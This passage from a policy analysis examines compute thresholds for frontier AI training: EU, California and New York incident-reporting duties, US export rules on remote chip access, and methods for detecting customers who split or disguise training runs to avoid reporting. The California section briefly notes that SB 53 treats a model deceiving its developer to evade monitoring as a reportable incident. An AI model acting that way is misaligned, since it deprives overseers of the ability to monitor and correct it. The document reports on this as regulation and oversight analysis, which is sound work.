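The notice duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or impose fines under these provisions until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it also applies to false or misleading answers. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It does not require the Commission to publish the notices, so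 outsiders may never see how early a developer filed.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Once a model falls into the EU's systemic-risk category, its developer must report serious incidents "without undue delay". This duty has no numerical trigger of its own. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights.

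The EU's code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, gives specific deadlines for a first report.

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

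As with SARs, the deadlines start only when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. That may take a long time, because a hospital under attack has no obvious way to know which model the attackers used. The code is also voluntary. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, which left it subject to the Act's vaguer standard.

### Incident deadlines in California and New York

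California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law does not require developers to report crossing the threshold itself.

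The definition covers deaths and injuries resulting from stolen model parameters or from loss of control over a model. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Recognising such deception takes as much judgment as recognising money laundering. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are due on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed an incident.

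New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. California's ordinary deadline is 15 days. Under either law, a slow internal investigation can delay the start of the reporting period.

These laws make AI developers report their own failures, whereas banks report their customers. An incident report can alarm customers and investors, so a developer's incentives are closer to a drug distributor's than to a bank's. In the simplified version of Takáts's model, a firm reports if the chance that a case is reportable exceeds (c + m)/(qF). Suppose a report would cost a developer $10 million in lost business and the chance of punishment for silence is 10%. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so the expected fine is $100,000 and the developer saves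 money by staying silent even if the case is certain to be reportable. An EU fine could reach $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. With that fine, the developer would report if the chance that the case is reportable exceeded about 17%.

The calculation leaves out several reasons to be honest. A concealed incident may come out later and harm the company more than reporting it would have, and California protects employees who report serious dangers. Its emergency office must also accept reports from the public, so the state does not depend entirely on the developer. But the fine alone is a weak incentive, and it applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must report but does not face the fine.

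### Lists of remote users in export applications

The newest of these duties to name individual users of computing power comes from export control. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell certain AI chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with limited memory speed and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

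The buyer may be a data centre that rents the chips out, so BIS may know the buyer without knowing who will use them. An applicant must list any intended remote users located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. It may have to get these names from the buyer or another party to the sale. The applicant must also describe the buyer's KYC checks and confirm that military users and other barred parties will not get remote access.

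None of the three triggers describes this duty exactly. It arises when a firm applies for a licence. It is automatic, like a threshold report, but the firm chooses when to apply and has a strong reason to complete the form. If the list is missing or unconvincing, BIS can refuse the licence before any chip leaves the United States. A regulator that receives a late SAR has no comparable power over the money.

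The list also goes out of date quickly, because it names the customers a data centre expects on the day of the application, while the chips may stay in use for years. The rule sets no date for updating the list, although an individual licence could. The rule does bar a data centre that rents out the chips from passing on parameters trained on them to any user not named on the licence, unless BIS agrees. BIS plans to check certifications routinely, but a false or outdated customer list would be hard to detect from Washington.

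BIS expects about 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in the form, but it is hardly enough to find out who will rent a Chinese data centre's chips and who owns those companies.

The January rule requires customers' names regardless of how much computing power each customer will use. Another rule from BIS (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence if the exporter knows that a data centre will supply certain foreign companies with more than a fixed total of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

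## Splitting computing work to stay below a threshold

Customers can stay below a threshold on computing power as they do with the $10,000 threshold on cash, by splitting the activity into parts that are each too small to report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this compute structuring. They also use the term for work that a customer disguises so that the cloud company renting out the chips does not recognise it as training. They describe three forms of compute structuring.

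| Form | What the customer does | What passes between the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Trains the model in several jobs, one after another, perhaps under different accounts or at different providers | The partly trained model, once per job |
| Parallel | Trains the model in several places at once | Regular updates, so that the copies stay in step |
| Disguised | Makes training look like other work, such as a weather simulation | Nothing, since there may be only one job |

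The last column shows how splitting a training run differs from splitting cash deposits. The parts of a training run normally have to exchange data, which a provider may notice, whereas a launderer's four deposits of $9,000 don't depend on one another.

In the EU, the 10^25 threshold applies to all the operations used to train a model, so splitting a run does not change the developer's own legal position. A developer that trains a model in ten jobs must itself add up the operations from all ten. Detection by cloud companies matters when the developer does not report honestly.

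### What a cloud company can observe

Seferis and Fist base their account of what providers can measure on *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper that Fist wrote with Lennart Heim and others.

| Information | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and how long the customer wants them | Yes, because it has to reserve them |
| Traffic between machines, data entering and leaving, electricity use | Yes, because it monitors its equipment |
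| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some providers collect this, using existing tools |
| The customer's code, data and training settings | No, because collecting them would breach the customer's privacy |

The first two rows are enough to calculate an upper limit on the operations a customer performs, but not to determine what the operations are for. A company training a model and a company running a finished one for millions of users may both rent thousands of chips and keep them busy all day.

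### How the detection method works

Seferis and Fist's method first picks out jobs that could be training, then adds together each customer's jobs. It does not try to identify training with certainty.

1. The provider records three things about each job: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second, and the bandwidth, or how fast data moves between the machines.
2. If the customer declares the job to be training, or all three measures reach their limits, the provider labels it "training". If only one or two do, the label is "potentially training". If none does, the label is "non-training".
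3. The provider, or a central body that receives reports from several providers, collects all the jobs from one customer that could be training.
4. It adds up the jobs that follow one another, and also any simultaneous jobs that exchange large amounts of data.
5. If the combined operations or the combined speed reaches a limit, an official or the provider inspects the customer's work more closely.

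The limit on total operations is lower in the second step than in the fifth. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest labelling any single job of 10^24 operations or more, because a hundred jobs of that size would add up to the threshold. The calculation can include jobs that a customer has booked but not yet started, so the provider may be able to give a warning before any training starts.

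### Ten jobs that make up one run

Suppose a customer trains a model in ten jobs of 10^25 operations. Each job lasts ten days and starts when the previous one ends. No single job passes 10^26 operations, but together they reach that total in 100 days. Ten days are 864,000 seconds, so each job runs at

10^25 / 864,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second.

Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that nobody below it could train one of the most advanced models in less than three to four years. Three years are about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds. A customer who spread 10^26 operations evenly over that time would run at

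10^26 / (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second.

The first of the ten jobs exceeds this limit about elevenfold, so the provider would flag the customer without adding up the jobs. Cutting the run into 100 one-day jobs would make each job smaller but leave the speed the same. Pausing between jobs would not help much either. Even if the regulator counted idle days in the average speed, the customer would have to stretch the run to three years to get below the limit.

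In this example, anyone who completes 10^26 operations in less than three years must exceed the speed limit, so the separate test of total operations adds only slower runs. The speed limit also gives earlier warning, because a provider that tracked only the running total would not see it reach 10^26 until day 100, when the model was finished.

Seferis and Fist call a delay of three years or more "effectively safe", because by then other developers will have overtaken the customer and regulators will have had time to react. That reasoning works well if the worry is that a secretive developer will get ahead of everyone else, but less well if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model with that ability would still be dangerous after three years, although governments would have had longer to prepare.

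### How many ordinary customers the limit would flag

About 1,100 Nvidia H100 chips running at peak speed would reach the speed limit. The example run needs more than ten times as many. A higher limit would spare more ordinary customers but let faster runs go unnoticed.

| Time in which a customer at the limit could complete 10^26 operations | Speed limit (operations per second) | H100s at peak speed |
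|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.2 × 10^19 | 11,600 |
| 18 months | 2.1 × 10^18 | 2,100 |
| 3 years | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1,100 |
| 4 years | 7.9 × 10^17 | 800 |

Seferis and Fist assume that developers will want to finish a run within about 18 months, and note that a typical run takes about 100 days. They chose the longer period to leave a safety margin. A limit based on 18 months would therefore cover the developers they have in mind while exempting customers with 1,100 to 2,100 chips.

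The method is stricter than the table suggests because it counts theoretical operations, which assume that the chips always run at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, 1,100 H100s would take about seven years to perform 10^26 operations. The method would also flag a customer who used those chips for a single day and performed at most about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the legal threshold.

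A flag is only a reason to look more closely, and Seferis and Fist prefer an unnecessary inspection to a missed training run. They expect inspections to cost little because so few companies can pay for a frontier training run, which they put at around $100 million. But far more companies can pay for 1,100 chips. Nobody has published how many customers exceed the limit or how many of those are hiding a training run. In an invented example where 1,000 exceed it and two are hiding one, inspectors would have to clear 499 innocent customers for each guilty one, even if the method never missed a case.

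A rule that covered only customers who exceed the speed limit and also accumulate, say, 10^25 operations would exclude the shortest jobs. In the example, the provider would then flag the customer on day 10 instead of day 1, which is still early in the run. However, a customer with 1,100 H100s could reach 10^25 operations in about 110 days at peak speed, so many long-term customers would remain on the list.

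A lower legal threshold makes the problem worse. With the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and the same three-year rule, the speed limit would fall to the speed of about 106 H100s, or some 13 servers with eight chips each, which a university department might have.

Seferis and Fist say that regulators may also have to adjust the limits as training methods improve. They cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year. If regulators lowered the 10^26 threshold at that rate, it would be 27 times lower after three years, and the speed limit would fall from 1,100 H100s to about 40. Regulators could instead leave the threshold alone and concentrate on the most advanced models, but then developers could legally train today's dangerous models without a report.

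### Work split in parallel

A run is harder to recognise when a customer splits it among several places. If four companies each performed a quarter of the example run over the same 100 days, each would still exceed the speed limit, at about 2.9 × 10^18 operations per second. The provider would flag all four, but it would have to notice the data passing between them to learn that they were training one model.

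In ordinary training, that amount of data is enormous. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each taking two bytes, and training takes 100,000 steps. If the sites exchange a full set of updates after every step, each site sends 200 gigabytes per step and 20 million gigabytes in total. Developers normally handle this traffic by putting all the chips in one place and linking them with special high-speed connections.

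Researchers have found ways for each site to work alone for many steps between exchanges of updates. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced communication about 500 times while the models performed about as well as those trained normally. In the example, each site would then send 40,000 gigabytes over 100 days, or 400 gigabytes a day. Seferis and Fist argue that providers could still detect this, because a training job should not normally send data to the outside world and the updates would leave at regular intervals.

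The regular timing may matter more than the amount. A customer could easily move 400 gigabytes in a day by copying training data or backing up a model, so a limit low enough to catch the exchange would also catch a lot of routine copying.

The experiments used only four sites with eight chips each and models of at most one billion parameters. Seferis and Fist point out that this was about a thousandth of the scale of the largest runs, so the technique might not work for those. But the experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and their small size is weak evidence of what a well-funded developer could do by late 2026.

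Seferis and Fist say their method would fail for a run whose parts can train almost independently. Some models consist of many specialised sub-models, called experts, and researchers have trained small experts separately before combining them with a short final round of training. If that worked for the largest models, the parts would exchange almost no data, and each part might be small enough to look like ordinary work.

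A regulator could respond by adding up all of a customer's simultaneous jobs, whether or not they exchange data. This would catch a job that one customer had split into independent parts, but it would also count each large company's unrelated projects together. Seferis and Fist suggest a technical alternative in which chips certify what they have computed without revealing the customer's data. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimated that building this into chips and servers would take two to four years.

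### Disguised work

A customer might add fake internet traffic to a training job to make it look like a finished model answering users' questions. Seferis and Fist reply that a disguise can only add activity. The customer still has to perform all the operations the training requires, at the same speed, and the machines still have to exchange the same data. A job that exceeds the limits will therefore still exceed them when disguised.

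This argument is convincing about the flag, because the method flags any job above the limits, whatever it looks like. But the disguise may still work at the next step, when an inspector has to decide whether a flagged job is training or something harmless. The inspector normally cannot see the code or the data, and would probably have to ask the customer for an explanation and records, as a bank's analyst does after an alert. A customer who has disguised a training run will have prepared an explanation.

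### Providers, identities and shared reports

The method depends on the cloud market as well as the algorithm. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs, which would make it easy to combine those companies' reports. They add that the exact number is not important. The number matters more if customers can split runs into smaller parts, because many more companies can host a tenth of a large run than can host all of it.

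Reports from cloud companies don't cover a developer that owns its chips. The Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered such a developer by requiring anyone who acquired a very large cluster to report it. Neither kind of report would find smugglers, because those who bought chips illegally are unlikely to register them or to send anyone their usage records. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

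The method also adds up work by customer, so it works only if providers know who their customers are. Two companies with different names and the same owner would look like two customers, because the credit card numbers and billing addresses that providers collect would not reveal the common owner. The 2024 American proposal to require identity checks never took effect, although Seferis and Fist write that cloud companies must already verify their customers' identities.

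Finally, the providers would have to share what they know. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with codes to protect privacy. But all providers would have to give the same customer the same code, so somebody would still have to match the names. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, China and the EU would have to agree on a common body and procedure. They hope that companies might share information voluntarily in the meantime. In the United States, voluntary reports to the government could conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which critics also cited against the 2024 proposal.

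Seferis and Fist reached their conclusion by reasoning about each form of structuring and did not test the method on real workloads. Google and a supercomputing centre at MIT have published records of jobs on their machines, but those jobs do not resemble the largest training runs. A trial would need records from a provider that hosts such runs. It could measure how many ordinary customers the method flags and how long an inspector needs to clear one. These measurements would show better than further argument whether the method is practical.

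### The American rule on remote access

The US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 already contains an aggregation rule for computing power. BIS says the export rule is meant to stop companies from getting around restrictions on chip sales by renting the chips in other countries. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia, for example.

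The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

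This rule limits speed, as Seferis and Fist's proposal does, and the two limits are close. Chips with a combined TPP of 12,000,000 can perform about 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take 4.2 years, slightly longer than the three to four years that Seferis and Fist suggest. Because the rule is based on capacity instead of accumulated work, a customer gains nothing by dividing a run into shorter jobs on the same chips.

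The rule counts computing power at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 800 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, and splits them among several data centres, the rule counts them together only if those centres are linked.

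| Where the 800 chips are | Is the total above the threshold? |
|---|---|
| All in one data centre | Yes |
| 400 in each of two linked data centres | Yes |
| 400 in each of two data centres with no link | No, because each provides only about 6.3 million TPP |

The American rule therefore adds up the chips in one place, whereas Seferis and Fist would add up each customer's jobs. A supplier or operator can apply the rule without knowing what the customer rents from competitors. But if the customer rents 400 chips from each of two unrelated companies, neither will see a total above the threshold.

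It may also be hard to decide whether two data centres are linked. Almost all data centres have internet connections, so a connection alone cannot be enough to link them, but cloud companies routinely move customers' work between sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule might count those sites together. It also suggests that they consider keeping the computing power for Chinese and other listed customers separate.

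### What suppliers have to know

The licence duty depends on the supplier's "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. As in the 2024 cloud proposal, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), chip exporters and data centres must check their customers carefully, including indirect owners in the listed countries. A supplier that avoids asking who will use the chips therefore takes a legal risk.

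Suppose an American firm sells 5,000 chips to a data centre in Japan that has no Chinese customers. The firm needs no licence under this part of the rule. If, a year later, the data centre agrees to rent 800 of the chips to a Chinese company, the data centre's owner or operator must obtain a licence, even if neither has dealt with the American firm. The rule also applies when a foreign manufacturer has built the American chips into its own servers. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

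BIS will consider each licence application individually, but officials learn of a sale only if the supplier recognises that it needs a licence. A supplier that is honestly mistaken about its customer will not apply.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products in online shops or posts on social media. This gives customers a reason to describe their work inaccurately, and how customers use the chips is what providers are least able to check. Providers can count the chips that a Chinese online shop rents, but they usually can't see whether the shop is using them to recommend products or train a language model. Both uses can need a lot of computing power, so providers can't tell them apart by the number of chips alone.

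### Reporting conditions and industry reactions

The 12,000,000 TPP threshold triggers a duty to apply for a licence. The reporting conditions are in a different part of the rule, which requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the government receives certain reports. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly, and Morrison Foerster says the firm exporting or transferring the chips must file them. The reports are required regardless of the quantity of computing power, so splitting a shipment would not avoid them.

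The rule is already in force, but companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the size of the threshold and the way the rule combines data centres as key issues for them to raise. BIS now suggests that some of the data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies before November may have needed permission. Morrison Foerster calls this position "contestable", and BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014 support the industry on this point.

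Some suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarises a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips have told smaller cloud companies they will get no chips if they rent any capacity to Chinese firms. The rule would allow a data centre to rent 100 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence. But a seller cannot watch what the data centre does later, and losing one cloud company's business may seem safer than risking an investigation.

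The early cost appears large. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business would have exceeded the threshold, so not all of the total reflects excessive caution. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them in foreign data centres. American officials would then lose sight of the training, and the data centres' operators would see only the finished models running.

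## One training run under each trigger

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on rented chips between 1 March and 30 May. A run of this size is realistic. At a steady rate over 90 days, it would take about 64,000 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The developer's run would pass 10^26 operations after 45 days, on 15 April.

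### The day the authority finds out

Under the abandoned American proposal, developers would have reported planned runs on four fixed dates a year. A developer that had decided on this run by 15 January would have reported it 45 days before it started, but one that decided in late January could have waited until 15 April, when half the training was over.

If the developer instead has two weeks to report after crossing the threshold, the notice can arrive as late as day 59, with 31 days of training left.

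The date of a suspicion report depends on when the provider becomes suspicious. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested that providers track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. In this run, the 50% warning would come on day 23. If the provider found grounds for suspicion that day and took 30 days to file, as a bank may, the authority would learn of the run on day 53. A provider that became suspicious after day 60 could meet the 30-day deadline and still file after the run had ended.

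A request made only after release comes much later. If the developer tests the model for two months, releases it on day 150 and takes two weeks to answer the authority's questions, the answers arrive on day 164. If the developer kept the model for its own use, the authority might never know to ask about it.

| Who reports, and when | One provider | Three providers | Developer's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
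| Developer, before the run | 45 days before the start | The same | The same |
| Developer, two weeks after crossing 10^26 | Day 59 | Day 59 | Day 59 |
| Provider, two weeks after crossing 10^26 | Day 59 | Never | Never |
| Provider, 30 days after becoming suspicious at the 50% warning | Day 53 | Day 98 | Never |
| Developer, on request after release | Day 164 | Day 164 | Day 164 |

With three providers, each performs a third of the work, or about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, so none sees the threshold crossed. Each provider's 50% warning comes on day 68, and the suspicion reports arrive eight days after training ends. The 80% warning never comes, and if the developer used five providers, the 50% warning wouldn't come either.

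An official could find the run by adding up the providers' figures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate every customer's total operations, check them against billed chip-hours and send them to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) twice a year. But a report for the first half of the year could not arrive before 30 June, day 121. With monthly totals, the official could see at the end of April, on day 60, that the run had crossed the threshold. A limit on speed, such as the one Seferis and Fist propose, would flag the customer at all three providers on the first day.

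### Who must hold the duty

When a developer owns its chips, there is no outside provider to report its training run. This gap is large because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of them train large models themselves. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies could keep the same records on their own use, but expect the government would need new legal authority to require it. A company that monitors itself is also no more independent than a developer that files its own notice.

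Only a duty on the developer works in all three arrangements, provided the developer is honest. The provider's records are then most useful for checking the developer's claims. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, a failed Californian bill, would have placed duties on compute providers as well as developers.

As data centres get faster, it becomes more important that the developer reports before the run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the whole site could perform 10^26 operations in about two days and finish the invented run in four. A notice due two weeks after the run passed 10^26 operations would arrive well after training had ended. If the developer used only a tenth of the site, the run would take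 39 days, and the notice would be due just five days before it ended.

Larger runs, however, pass a fixed threshold earlier, which leaves more training time after the notice. A run of 10^27 operations over 90 days would pass 10^26 on day 9, so a notice two weeks later would leave 67 days of training. Epoch AI also finds that training time for the most advanced language models has grown about 40% a year since 2020, although it expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomic.

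### How many reports to expect

Each run above the threshold would produce at least one notice, so forecasts of the number of large models give a rough idea of the workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) makes its forecast in three steps.

1. They projected the total compute that the world would use for AI, with growth of about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of it on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
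3. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes as developers had from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projected the size of the largest run from spending, chip prices and training time, then estimated how many models would come close to that size. Both forecasts count all models released up to the date shown.

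| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

Epoch AI's central estimates imply about 68 new models a year above 10^26 between 2027 and 2030, or little more than one a week, so an agency could read every notice. The notices would also come from few companies. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says the Act's 10^26 threshold, combined with its $500 million revenue test, covers only a handful of developers.

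Firms could file more notices than these forecasts suggest. Neither forecast includes runs that developers abandon or models they never release, and Epoch AI counts a model and its later refinements as one. A law that required a separate notice for every refined version could produce many more.

The forecasts may also assume too much growth. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. But as of July 2026, the largest known run was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is barely more than the 4.6 × 10^26 Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than expected or developers are disclosing less.

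Even counts of existing models are uncertain. Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models, which runs to mid-2025, includes 33 that probably used at least 10^25 operations. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. When it estimates the number of operations from test scores, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The list gives GPT-4.5 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. But the low end of Epoch AI's separate estimate is 40,000 H100s running for 90 days, which would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% of peak speed. Outsiders can't tell whether the model passed the threshold, but OpenAI presumably can, which is a good reason to require the notice from the developer.

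### How a compute threshold ages

Inflation brings more transactions above the $10,000 cash threshold over time. Growth in training compute likewise brings more models above a compute threshold, but better algorithms also let developers train equally capable models below it. A compute threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones.

A threshold that moves with the largest run would solve the first problem. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule for models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 and the invented run would be reportable. If the largest run then grew fivefold, the threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 and an identical run would not be reportable, although its model would be no less dangerous. Developers would also need an official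 figure for the largest run, since companies do not always publish theirs.

Algorithmic progress is harder to handle because estimates of its speed differ widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests slower progress, equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. The table applies these rates to the invented model.

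| Fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^26 operations are enough | Operations needed after one year |
|---|---|---|
| By half every nine months | 9 months | 7.9 × 10^25 |
| Threefold a year | 7½ months | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| 60-fold a year | 2 months | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, another developer could train an equally capable model within a year without passing 10^26. Regulators could lower the threshold, but *The Closing Window* warns that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The EU AI Act allows changes to its threshold but has no automatic formula for them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

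#### Training after pretraining

Developers first pretrain a model on a huge, general collection of data, then improve it through post-training, for example by rewarding correct answers to difficult problems. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. New post-training methods then let developers get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. With the same saving, the developer in the example could match its model's performance using little more than 2 × 10^25 operations, which is far below the American threshold but above the EU's.

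The total also depends on what the law counts. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^25 to generate artificial training data and 10^25 for post-training. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but a rule that counted only pretraining would leave the model below 10^26. The EU counts all three activities. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard. Epoch AI raises the harder question of whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training data.

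#### Compute at run time

A finished model can also give better answers if it performs more operations on each question. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) therefore proposes a measure that combines training compute T with run-time compute R:

a log T + b log R

The weights a and b reflect how much each kind of compute improves performance. If the weights are equal, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations that uses ten times as much compute per answer as the invented model gets the same score. According to the paper, the measure is imperfect. It would also be an awkward trigger for a report, because R can change with every question and a customer can increase it long after the model's release.

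Run-time use is nevertheless growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Rules based only on training compute do not account for this growth.

### What a provider could find suspicious

A bank looks for signs of a crime, but training a large model is normally legal. Egan and Heim therefore propose that the government define "high-risk" customers for providers to report. Their suggested warning signs include:

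- a place on an American sanctions or export-control list
- owners, directors or large data transfers that link the customer to a country of concern
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than the most advanced models normally need
- use that doesn't match the customer's stated purpose

Most of these signs concern who the customer is, so a well-funded domestic company could train a dangerous model without showing any of them, and a harmless foreign customer might show several. A provider can check the official lists without suspecting the customer of anything, so that part of the duty would work more like a fixed rule.

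A mismatch between the customer's stated purpose and its use of the chips is the closest equivalent to a suspicious bank transaction. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) predicts that a large training run will keep tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, produce regular patterns of traffic between them and exchange little data with the internet. If a customer said it was running a public chatbot, so little internet traffic would be a reason to ask questions.

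Software could look for such patterns, but it would make mistakes. Researchers have classified AI workloads on an MIT supercomputer with 95% accuracy, and *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a 5% error rate may still be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer. Suppose providers host 10,000 large jobs a year and 70 are reportable training runs. Software that recognised 95% of those runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the other jobs would produce about 67 correct reports and 497 false ones, so only about one report in eight would be correct.

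Misuse of a finished model would be even harder to recognise. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that providers might notice unusually heavy computation by someone using AI to search for software vulnerabilities, but that such use is unlikely to stand out from other customers' work.

#### Too many reports or too few

Providers would over-report or under-report depending largely on whether they lose the customer by reporting. Suppose the invented run brings the provider $200 million in revenue and $40 million in profit. That revenue is about what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4.5. The 2024 American proposal would have allowed a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, here $400 million. With a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is $40 million, equal to the profit.

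In the simplified version of Takáts's model, a provider that would lose the customer gains nothing by reporting, even when it is certain that the run is reportable. It would probably stay silent, as drug distributors often did. If the report stays secret and the provider keeps the customer, it loses only the cost of the paperwork. At $10,000 per report, it would report any customer whose run had more than a 0.025% chance of being reportable. Secrecy could therefore turn under-reporting into defensive filing. But the secrecy might not last, because a developer that received detailed questions from an official soon after renting 64,000 chips would probably guess who had reported it.

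### Arguments over KYC-based reporting

Egan and Heim argue mainly that rented computing power is easier to control than exported chips. A government can't recall a chip once it has left the country, but a provider can cut off a customer at any time. They add that a provider could use its billing records to identify customers approaching a high threshold, without looking at anyone's code or data.

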